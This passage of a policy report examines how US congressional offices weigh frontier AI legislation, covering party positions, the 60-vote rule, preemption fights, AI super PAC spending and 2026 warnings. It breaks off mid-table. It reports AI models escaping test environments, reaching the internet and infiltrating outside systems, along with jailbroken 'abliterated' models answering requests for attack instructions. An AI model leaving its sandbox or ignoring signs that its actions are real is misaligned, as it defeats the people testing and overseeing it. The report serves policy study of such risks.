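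García Martínez also found that the campaign got easier once it had 40 or 50 supporters, because legislators began introducing colleagues to ControlAI. This could explain part of the higher signing rate. ControlAI has published no comparable list of supporters in Congress, so its American staff may still be in the difficult early stage.

The main evidence on the other side is Green-Lowe's report that talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When the center talked about mandatory audits, aides invited it back to meet more senior colleagues. This is one advocate's impression, from a period that ended in May 2025, but it is fairly credible. Green-Lowe had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly aides reacted to a ban or pause, because he believed that a global moratorium would protect people better than audits if countries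 could enforce it.

His experience bears on what a group requests but gives little guidance on how frankly it should describe the danger. The center told aides openly that it worried about bioweapons, runaway improvement in AI and people gradually losing power to machines, and some aides who heard this kept inviting it back. British legislators also accepted alarming language alongside a moderate request. The evidence from both countries suggests that a group can talk about extinction and still keep an office engaged, as long as it asks for something the office can imagine doing.

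A drawback of starting with nearer harms is that aides who hear mostly about terrorism will write bills about it. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues introduced a bill on advanced AI that dealt only with misuse involving weapons of mass destruction. Green-Lowe complained that it did nothing about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Wasil had listed loss of control among other dangers but rarely made it the main point, and later wished he had emphasized it more.

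People can disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, or about whether a ban would just give China the lead. ControlAI therefore goes too far when it suggests that extinction risk involves little political conflict because hardly anyone wants to die. The week the Sanders-Casar bill came out, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Miotti and colleagues estimate the chance of an international ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, figures they describe as mostly gut feeling.

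A group could test part of this dispute cheaply, using the method Kalla and Broockman used to study donors' access. It would randomly split the 535 offices in half, then send one half a meeting request that mentions extinction and the other half a request that mentions cyberattacks, with the same bill attached to both. If 20% of one half agreed to meet and 30% of the other, the 10-point difference would exceed the margin of error of about 7 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test would measure only who gets a meeting, so the group would have to follow the offices for another year or so to see which ones cosponsored anything.

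## Party, leadership, voters and campaign money

An aide who has heard from companies and safety groups may think an AI bill is a good one and still advise the member against it, because the member also has to be able to afford the vote. No office seems to have published how it judges this. Public comments by members and party leaders suggest that an aide would look at six things:

- The party: have most of its members taken a side?
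- The committee chair: will there be a markup?
- The floor leaders: will they find time for a vote?
- The White House: would the president sign the bill, or attack those who support it?
- Voters: would people at home notice, and would they mind?
- Campaign money: who might spend against the member in the next election?

The answers matter more to some members than to others. Representatives face voters every two years and senators every six. Departing members have the most freedom. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, publicly disagreed when President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

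### Where the parties stand

The NOTUS database of members' views on AI is the most useful record of party positions. In spring 2026, the reporter Anusha Mathur collected public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible, then labeled each member generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Mathur usually labeled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards, and positive if they wanted deregulation to speed up AI. Mathur emailed every member to ask whether the label was fair. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response.

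The database covers 256 members, just under half of Congress (the article's party totals add up to 255). Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view.

Mathur acknowledges that the sorting was subjective. The members who had said enough to be classified may also differ from the rest, who may not have made up their minds. A general attitude to AI is only a rough guide to how a member will vote or what an aide thinks of a bill.

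Mathur describes anxious calls, emails and texts from Democrats' communications aides, who argued that "critical" was too simple a word for their boss. The first version of the database listed a dozen more Democrats as critical. Representative Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to a revolution, but his office then sent a statement that also praised AI innovation, and Mathur moved him to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and its aide wanted the member listed as very positive.

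Twelve members make up about 9% of the 134 Democrats. Without the changes, close to 70% of Democrats would have been critical, which mirrors the Republican figure. So the gap between the two parties' totals partly reflects how staff want their members to look.

The parties look less divided in Newsweek's scores, which rate every member from one (a skeptic of AI) to five (a booster). Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that the results were mostly mixed across party lines, except on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. For an aide working on an audit bill, a colleague's statements about data centers may therefore be a poor guide to that colleague's position on the bill.

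Other evidence also suggests agreement between the parties. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 to 2. None of the Republicans who spoke to NOTUS opposed all regulation, although Representative Tom McClintock of California came close, saying, "The less government is involved in this, the better." The main House and Senate bills on frontier AI have sponsors from both parties. But two sponsors are far from a majority, and the most lopsided votes have been on fake sexual images and on a proposal that almost nobody wanted to defend.

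### Sixty votes in the Senate

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but it normally needs 60 votes to end debate first. Refusing to end debate is called a filibuster. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) explains that 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports, and that they no longer have to keep talking to do it.

Republicans went into the November 2026 elections with 53 Senate seats. Democrats gained nine and will have 56 in January, counting two independents (Stevenson 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Winners of special elections can take their seats early, so the Republican majority may narrow slightly before then.

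| | Before the election | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican senators | 53 | 44 |
| Democrats and allied independents | 47 | 56 |
| Votes the majority needs from the other party to end debate | 7 | 4 |
| Republican votes Democrats need to override a veto | 20 | 11 |

Four Republicans may not sound like many, but Democrats will rarely all agree on an AI bill. If some of them vote no, the number of Republicans needed is

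60 − (56 − d) = 4 + d

where d is the number of Democrats who defect. Suppose that a bill overrides state AI laws and ten Democrats oppose it for that reason. It then needs 14 Republicans. Removing the state-law clause might win back the ten Democrats but lose Republicans who supported the bill only because of it. An aide to a Republican who is open to AI rules can expect calls from both parties, because that member's vote is worth a lot.

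The House has no such rule, so the majority party can pass a bill without votes from the other party. Stevenson cites an NBC News estimate that Democrats will hold 259 seats to the Republicans' 176. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes, so the Democrats would need 31 Republicans to join them. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Newsweek that coalitions of this size were no longer inconceivable, because Trump is about as weak as he has been in either term.

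Senate Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority. Chuck Schumer, whom they re-elected as leader on December 1, has refused to say whether he would try. Chris Van Hollen, who ran against him and lost, wanted to abolish it. Until the rule changes, an aide has to assume that an AI bill needs some support from both parties.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption has divided Republicans more than any other AI issue. Its supporters have tried several routes since 2025.

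| Date | Route | What it would do to state law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget bill | Block most state AI rules for ten years, later cut to five | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defense bill | Override state AI rules | Leaders dropped the idea |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenge state laws in court and threaten states' funding | Overrides no law by itself |
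| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress to override state AI laws | Congress has not passed it |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Block state rules on model development for three years | Sponsors narrowed the clause |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Replace state rules on catastrophic risk | Pending |
| September 2026 | Senate talks | Override state AI laws | No bill yet |

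House Republicans put the 2025 moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill that the Senate could pass without 60 votes. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules for such bills. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and offered the amendment to remove the moratorium. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced his retirement two days earlier, cast the only vote against removal.

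Cruz supported preemption, but he was one of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it on the record. An aide who took the vote as proof that a Republican senator would oppose a later version could have been badly wrong.

That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill and gave up when members of both parties objected. Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money.

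The order also directed White House advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but leave alone state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions covered some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The order left Republican staff in no doubt about what the president wanted, which made it harder for them to advise a member to vote no.

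The White House sent Congress its AI framework in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) describes it as a plan to help the industry while keeping some safeguards, and says it was unlikely to succeed because Congress was busy with the Iran war and government funding. Senior aides were just as doubtful when the Canvass surveyed them that April.

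The two House texts that followed offered the states more in return. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) notes that the June draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. Some Democrats still objected to losing state laws, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, though, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was citing Representative Lori Trahan's work on the draft as an example of what the party had done on AI.

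States have kept legislating. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reports that California enacted two more AI safety laws, one on independent assessments of frontier models and one creating a register of AI auditors. Each such law gives companies another reason to want preemption and that state's members of Congress another law to defend. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

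Most attempts at preemption have been narrower than the one before. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state rules without replacing them, whereas the FRONTIER Act replaces a few state rules with federal ones. An aide whose member voted to remove the moratorium could defend a vote for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, but would need to have an explanation ready before reporters asked.

### Cruz and Hawley

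Among Republicans, the clearest disagreement about AI rules is between Cruz and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, and neither senator's position is fully explained by whether he likes technology companies.

Cruz argues that American companies came to dominate the internet because the United States regulated it lightly in the 1990s while Europe did not. He thinks that fifty sets of state rules would throw away the same advantage in AI and help China. On this view, a state law burdens the whole country, because a developer has to design its product for the strictest state. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules that get in the way of new products.

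In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), Hawley said that meeting parents whose children had died or hurt themselves after using chatbots had convinced him that Congress must act. He also talked about electricity bills and jobs, and said Republicans should be "on the side of working people". He opposed Cruz's attempts to put a moratorium into spending bills. Hawley's bills would keep minors away from some chatbots, make companies disclose AI-related layoffs and stop developers from training models on copyrighted work.

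Cruz and Hawley both worry about China, but Cruz concludes that American companies need fewer rules, while Hawley wants to restrict their work with Chinese partners. Hawley also has political reasons for his position, since he may run for president in 2028 and is betting that Republican voters will turn against the industry.

How Hawley became interested in frontier AI matters to anyone who wants Republican votes on it. He seems to have been drawn in mainly by concerns about children and household costs, but he also sponsors a bill to test advanced models for loss of control. LaCasse reports that in September 2026 he sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack by one of its models on another company. An aide to a similar Republican might be more persuasive by connecting an audit bill to distrust of big technology companies than by citing computer scientists.

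### Leaders and the White House

Most Republicans take a position somewhere between Cruz and Hawley, and their staff look to party leaders for a signal. In mid-September 2026, after well-known figures in the industry had issued new warnings, Roll Call reported these positions:

| Person | Role at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | Against new restrictions from Congress; says the government has enough power already |
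| Mike Johnson | Speaker of the House | Companies can police themselves; a moratorium on AI would help China |
| John Thune | Senate majority leader | Working on a bill, but unsure it will get any traction |
| John Barrasso | Senate majority whip | Sees nothing ready for a vote |
| Ted Cruz | Chair, Senate Commerce | Wants a markup if both parties agree |
| Maria Cantwell | Ranking member, Senate Commerce | Against overriding state laws with a weak federal standard |

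A Republican aide would have found no party line to follow, because the majority leader was writing a kind of bill the president said was unnecessary. Senators who attended that week's Republican policy lunch said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth. The safest advice was to wait, and most offices presumably did. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards.

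Trump's position has since become harder to read. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An aide could use the first remark to defend a Republican's vote for a modest bill, but the second suggests that he would still likely veto anything strict.

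The congressional jobs in the table change hands in January. Cantwell, who was not part of the Senate talks, would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee. She wants strong federal standards with independent testing, so she may delay bills that Cruz would have scheduled and advance some that he blocked. In the House, Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with the power to compel testimony. According to LaCasse, Jeffries is reportedly open to the idea, but Democrats on committees that already oversee AI could resist losing some of their jurisdiction.

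### The talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

The Senate came closest to a frontier AI bill in 2026 when Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated over one. In the last Congress, a Senate committee approved an earlier bill by Thune and Klobuchar on AI innovation and accountability. People familiar with the new talks told Semafor that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, one of the September warnings, was a large part of the motivation. They thought the bill could be ready within a week.

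*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft bill. The bill would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. This is a trade between the parties, in which Democrats get stronger federal powers and Republicans get the override of state laws.

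OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter and had emailed congressional offices urging them to act. But Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry regulate itself. That fear is hard to reconcile with a power to block models. The critics may have doubted that the power would remain after the negotiation, or that this administration would use it.

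The talks then lost momentum quickly:

- September 11: Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed about how far to go, although the bill was still the likeliest route to a law that year.
- September 16: Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before the elections to be almost gone. The same day, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick way for them to do it.
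- September 29: Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the new Congress, and added "I'm frustrated by that."

No bill or markup seems to have appeared since, and time has nearly run out. Because of the election, Democrats will gain nine Senate seats and the committee chairs in January, so they have little reason to accept a weak bill now. Republicans who want preemption have more reason to hurry, but they still need at least seven Democrats to end debate.

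### Why must-pass bills matter

A standalone frontier AI bill needs time on the Senate floor, 60 votes and a president willing to sign it. Attaching it to a must-pass bill makes each of these easier to get. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than sixty years, and leaders always find time for it. A senator who would vote against an AI audit program alone may not want to vote against military pay to stop it. The president would have to veto the whole defense bill to block the AI section.

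Supporters of preemption have used the same method. Even when a measure's stand-alone bill is stuck in committee, an aide who opposes it has to search the defense and spending bills for its text. These bills run to thousands of pages, and the final version often appears only a few days before the vote.

A determined minority can still keep a provision out of the defense bill. The bill needs votes from both parties, so its negotiators tend to drop anything that could lose those votes, as they did with preemption in December 2025. A voluntary testing program has a good chance of surviving these negotiations, but a power to block models probably doesn't unless leaders in both parties want it.

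Budget reconciliation is the other shortcut. It lets a bill pass the Senate with 51 votes, but the president can still veto the bill, and its contents must concern spending and taxes. Money for government AI testers might qualify, but a rule requiring companies to hire auditors almost certainly wouldn't.

An amendment to the defense bill is also less work for a personal office than being the lead sponsor of a bill. The aide needs a page or two of text and a friendly member on the Armed Services Committee, and has to meet the committee's submission deadline.

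### What voters want and what they vote on

Public support for AI rules is very high. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. According to Rouhandeh, a CNN poll in September found that over three-quarters of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

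Most Republicans in the Quinnipiac poll must have favored guardrails. If Republicans were 30% of the sample and made up the entire 9% who did not favor guardrails, 21 of every 30 Republicans, or 70%, would still have favored them.

This support for guardrails influences congressional offices less than one might expect. "Guardrails" could mean voluntary guidelines, yearly audits or a ban on superintelligence, so nearly any member can claim to agree with the 91%. The poll also doesn't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, if 91% want guardrails but only 1% would switch candidates over them, 3,000 votes depend on the issue. If 5% would switch over electricity prices, 15,000 votes depend on that, and the aide who covers energy will get more of the member's time. Offices have to make some comparison like this, and senior aides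 are poor at guessing constituents' opinions in the first place.

Data centers are different because people can see them and may think they are paying for them. Rouhandeh reports that about seven in ten Americans oppose building them in their communities. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. A member who hears constantly about AI from constituents may be hearing mostly about data centers.

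AI may be moving up voters' list of priorities. Representative Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who toured the student exhibits, told Politico that AI is consistently one of the top issues voters raise with him, if not the top one. Foster is known for his work on technology and is pushing for a select committee on AI, so voters may raise it with him more often than with other members. A legislative correspondent in any office could check this by counting letters and calls about AI, separating those about power bills and jobs from those about losing control of AI.

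### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
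| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The donor figures come from federal filings reviewed in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

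AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Other totals are lower because they cover different groups or end earlier. Newsweek, for example, counted about $29 million in direct spending by groups that favor the AI industry, $18.5 million of it on Republicans.

The largest sum went into a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers.

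| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Most or all of $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), shared with an allied group | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
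| Montana 1st | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat is ambiguous evidence that sponsoring an AI safety bill is politically risky. His side outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and still lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. An aide could reasonably tell a member that a safety bill may attract $8 million in attacks and $15 million in support, and that neither sum obviously decided the race.

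After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left, according to Stan. In South Carolina, the money may have hurt Graham, because her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

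In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. This is poor evidence about AI, since Republicans did very badly in close races that night, whoever paid for their advertising. A high success rate would be equally poor evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, reached a 92% success rate by winning all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

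Fairshake is the model for the AI networks, and its influence doesn't depend only on winning. A super PAC can afford to attack very few members, but every member considering a bill has to wonder about being one of them. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes from this fear, and that the 2026 results have weakened it. If so, those results should also make members less afraid of AI money.

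There is no public evidence that a congressional office changed its position on an AI bill because of this money. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that such spending "obviously affects members of Congress", and Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, said, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." Fear of the spending might explain some of the anxious calls from Democratic staff, but the members they work for also worry about China and about sounding hostile to business.

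The timing of the bills counts somewhat against Massie. In July 2026, the month after Bores lost, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The money evidently didn't deter those sponsors. It could still have deterred others, but an aide's private advice not to cosponsor leaves no public record. Comparing members facing close primaries with members who weren't could help show whether the first group became less willing to cosponsor AI safety bills after June.

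## What shapes staff views of frontier AI risk

By December 2026, members of both parties had backed bills on frontier AI risk. It is less clear what persuaded the aides who worked on those bills, or whether they had needed persuading. News reports on Congress and AI mostly quote members, and usually cite staff for facts: a committee aide described the classified company briefings in April, Representative Lori Trahan's deputy chief of staff outlined her plans for 2027, and unnamed aides told Roll Call which earlier bill Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were building on. None of these aides gave a personal opinion of the danger, so anyone studying staff views has to infer them from what members said and did.

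### Four different dangers

An aide who hears that AI could cause a catastrophe has to work out which risk is meant. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* divides the fears into people using AI as a weapon, AI systems escaping human control, and AI improving AI faster than people can follow. Since the weapons could be biological or digital, there are four claims to evaluate, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

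| Claim | Public evidence by December 2026 | Still missing | Committees with a reason to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could help someone make a biological weapon | Models without safeguards give instructions for violent attacks | Proof that a novice could get from instructions to a working pathogen | Homeland Security; House Energy and Commerce, which handles public health |
| AI could carry out cyberattacks by itself | Models have broken into real companies' systems | An attack of this kind that caused mass damage | Homeland Security, Intelligence, Armed Services |
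| People could lose control of an AI system | Models have left their test environments without permission | A system that stayed free after people tried to stop it | House Science, Senate Commerce |
| AI could speed up AI research until nobody can follow it | Models write code for their own developers | An agreed public measure of how much faster research now goes | No obvious one |

On biological weapons, an aide needs to know the uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of success:

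uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

A model that only repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift, even if the text looks frightening. Uplift could be large if the model can work out why an experiment failed, even when its answers contain nothing shocking. Researchers can estimate uplift by giving two similar groups the same harmless laboratory task and letting only one group use the model. When a visitor brings in a printout of alarming model output, an aide can ask whether anyone has run that comparison.

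Cyberattacks are the best documented of the four dangers and the easiest for Congress to understand, because several committees already have staff who work on hacking. The evidence on loss of control comes largely from the same incidents, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A model that gets into the wrong computer during a test has temporarily escaped its limits, but this falls far short of becoming impossible to switch off.

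The fourth claim is the hardest to check because the evidence is inside the companies. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now write internal code. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, shares the fear of a rapid cycle of self-improvement and expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment methods improve. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (May 2026) argued that the White House was concentrating on tests of public products and missing the risks inside the labs. Legislative assistants have no particular committee to consult for a second opinion on these risks.

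### The warnings of 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists, executives and other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave aides names to cite, but it contained no specific request to Congress.

Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine closed forums to frontier AI risk. On December 6, 2023, he and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young heard from experts at the forum, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". A year later, the House task force report had no chapter on catastrophe. Policymakers elsewhere had also moved away from existential risk by the international AI summit in Paris in early 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

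Interest in Congress faded within about a year, except in a few offices. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing that autumn, were still pressing for a bill on advanced models three years later.

### Mythos and the demonstrations of April 2026

The subject came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. On April 16, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an Associated Press report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, says that many members openly worried about Mythos. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in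 Congress to put sensible guardrails in place before it was too late.

Other members asked about fake pornography, energy use, federal workers' use of chatbots, and military AI that might refuse an order. One asked how districts could attract AI firms. Aides usually help prepare such questions, so the range of topics suggests that the members' offices did not agree on what the AI problem was.

Six days later, researchers from a Homeland Security center that studies terrorism let members and staff try AI models without safeguards, according to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico story reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino of New York, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said models had answered a question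 about making a nuclear bomb. Politico quoted only members, and none mentioned a pathogen.

Some of the models were "abliterated", meaning that someone had disabled their ability to refuse harmful requests. People generally do this to open-weight models because it requires access to the parameters. The demonstration was therefore better evidence about models that anyone can download and alter than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. An aide might have left thinking that Congress should make those companies improve their safeguards, but a rule on a company's own chatbot wouldn't cover the downloadable models.

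What followed came mostly from people who already worked on the issue:

- May 13: Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to five senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI, including Mythos. Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) shows that he praised the administration's efforts while asking for a more focused approach.
- June 4: Trahan and Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act. Days later Trahan spoke of an "urgent need" for federal rules and hoped for action that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).
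- June 26: Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report about a prominent House Republican who was still "scared" by a private demonstration and thought most colleagues didn't grasp what it meant. The headline mentions kidnapping a lawmaker, so this may well have been the April session.

The effect seems to have lasted at least two months for a few members. The Washington Times piece said in late May that Congress as a whole had done little about Mythos.

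### The break-ins and the employees' letter

That summer, several developers' models got into real outside systems during tests. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, describes how OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between July 30 and September 9. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar ones at Meta and Google.

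The details of these incidents matter for judging the risk of loss of control. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic called this behavior reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

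Congress reacted faster than it had to Mythos. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the OpenAI incident. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill and wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had done things its designers didn't intend, according to Reuters. Committee staff have to read and compare the answers to a letter like that, which keeps some of them working on the subject. On December 4, an Associated Press story about Congress and AI still opened with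 these attacks.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. No congressional office seems to have announced a bill, a hearing or a change of position in response.

One explanation is that Congress was about to leave for its August recess. The request was also hard for a legislative assistant to act on because it concerned international cooperation, which is mainly the administration's job, and tools that still had to be developed. A version of the idea appeared in a bill that December, but nothing public connects the bill to the letter.

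### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, then got far more attention than the 1,100. He quit Anthropic on September 8 after four months there and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

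An aide who has to explain that number to a member could start by converting it. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would work out, for one two-year Congress, to

1 − 0.9^(2/10) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The real risk presumably changes as models improve, and nobody measured the 10% in the way that insurers measure car accidents. Axios points out that such a figure can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But 2% would still be a very high chance of that outcome.

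Within three days, dozens of members had called for action, most of them Democrats, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on model testing, chips and cyberattacks. Everett and Gold reported that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass, without a recorded vote, a bill for a kill switch that companies rather than the government would control.

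*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) first reported that Bernie Sanders had scheduled a private briefing for senators of both parties on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), the planned speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra was a sensible choice because aides can question an investigator about facts as well as forecasts.

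Others were unmoved. Pentagon officials attributed the warnings to a recurring panic about data centers, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). The ranking Democrat on one committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that extreme predictions usually undermined the credibility of whoever brought them. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because "it would be a waste" to have staff learn extensively about AI when the panel could do the work. There are few public accounts of how a member decides what staff should know. An aide in that office could be very worried about AI and still not be allowed to spend a week on it.

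The House soon left for six weeks, and Senate talks on a bill stalled before the end of the month. By late October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, described them as "becoming a monumental political liability".

The interest survived all the same. Senate Democrats were debating a select committee again in November, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In early December, three serious bills were on the table, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

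| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|---|
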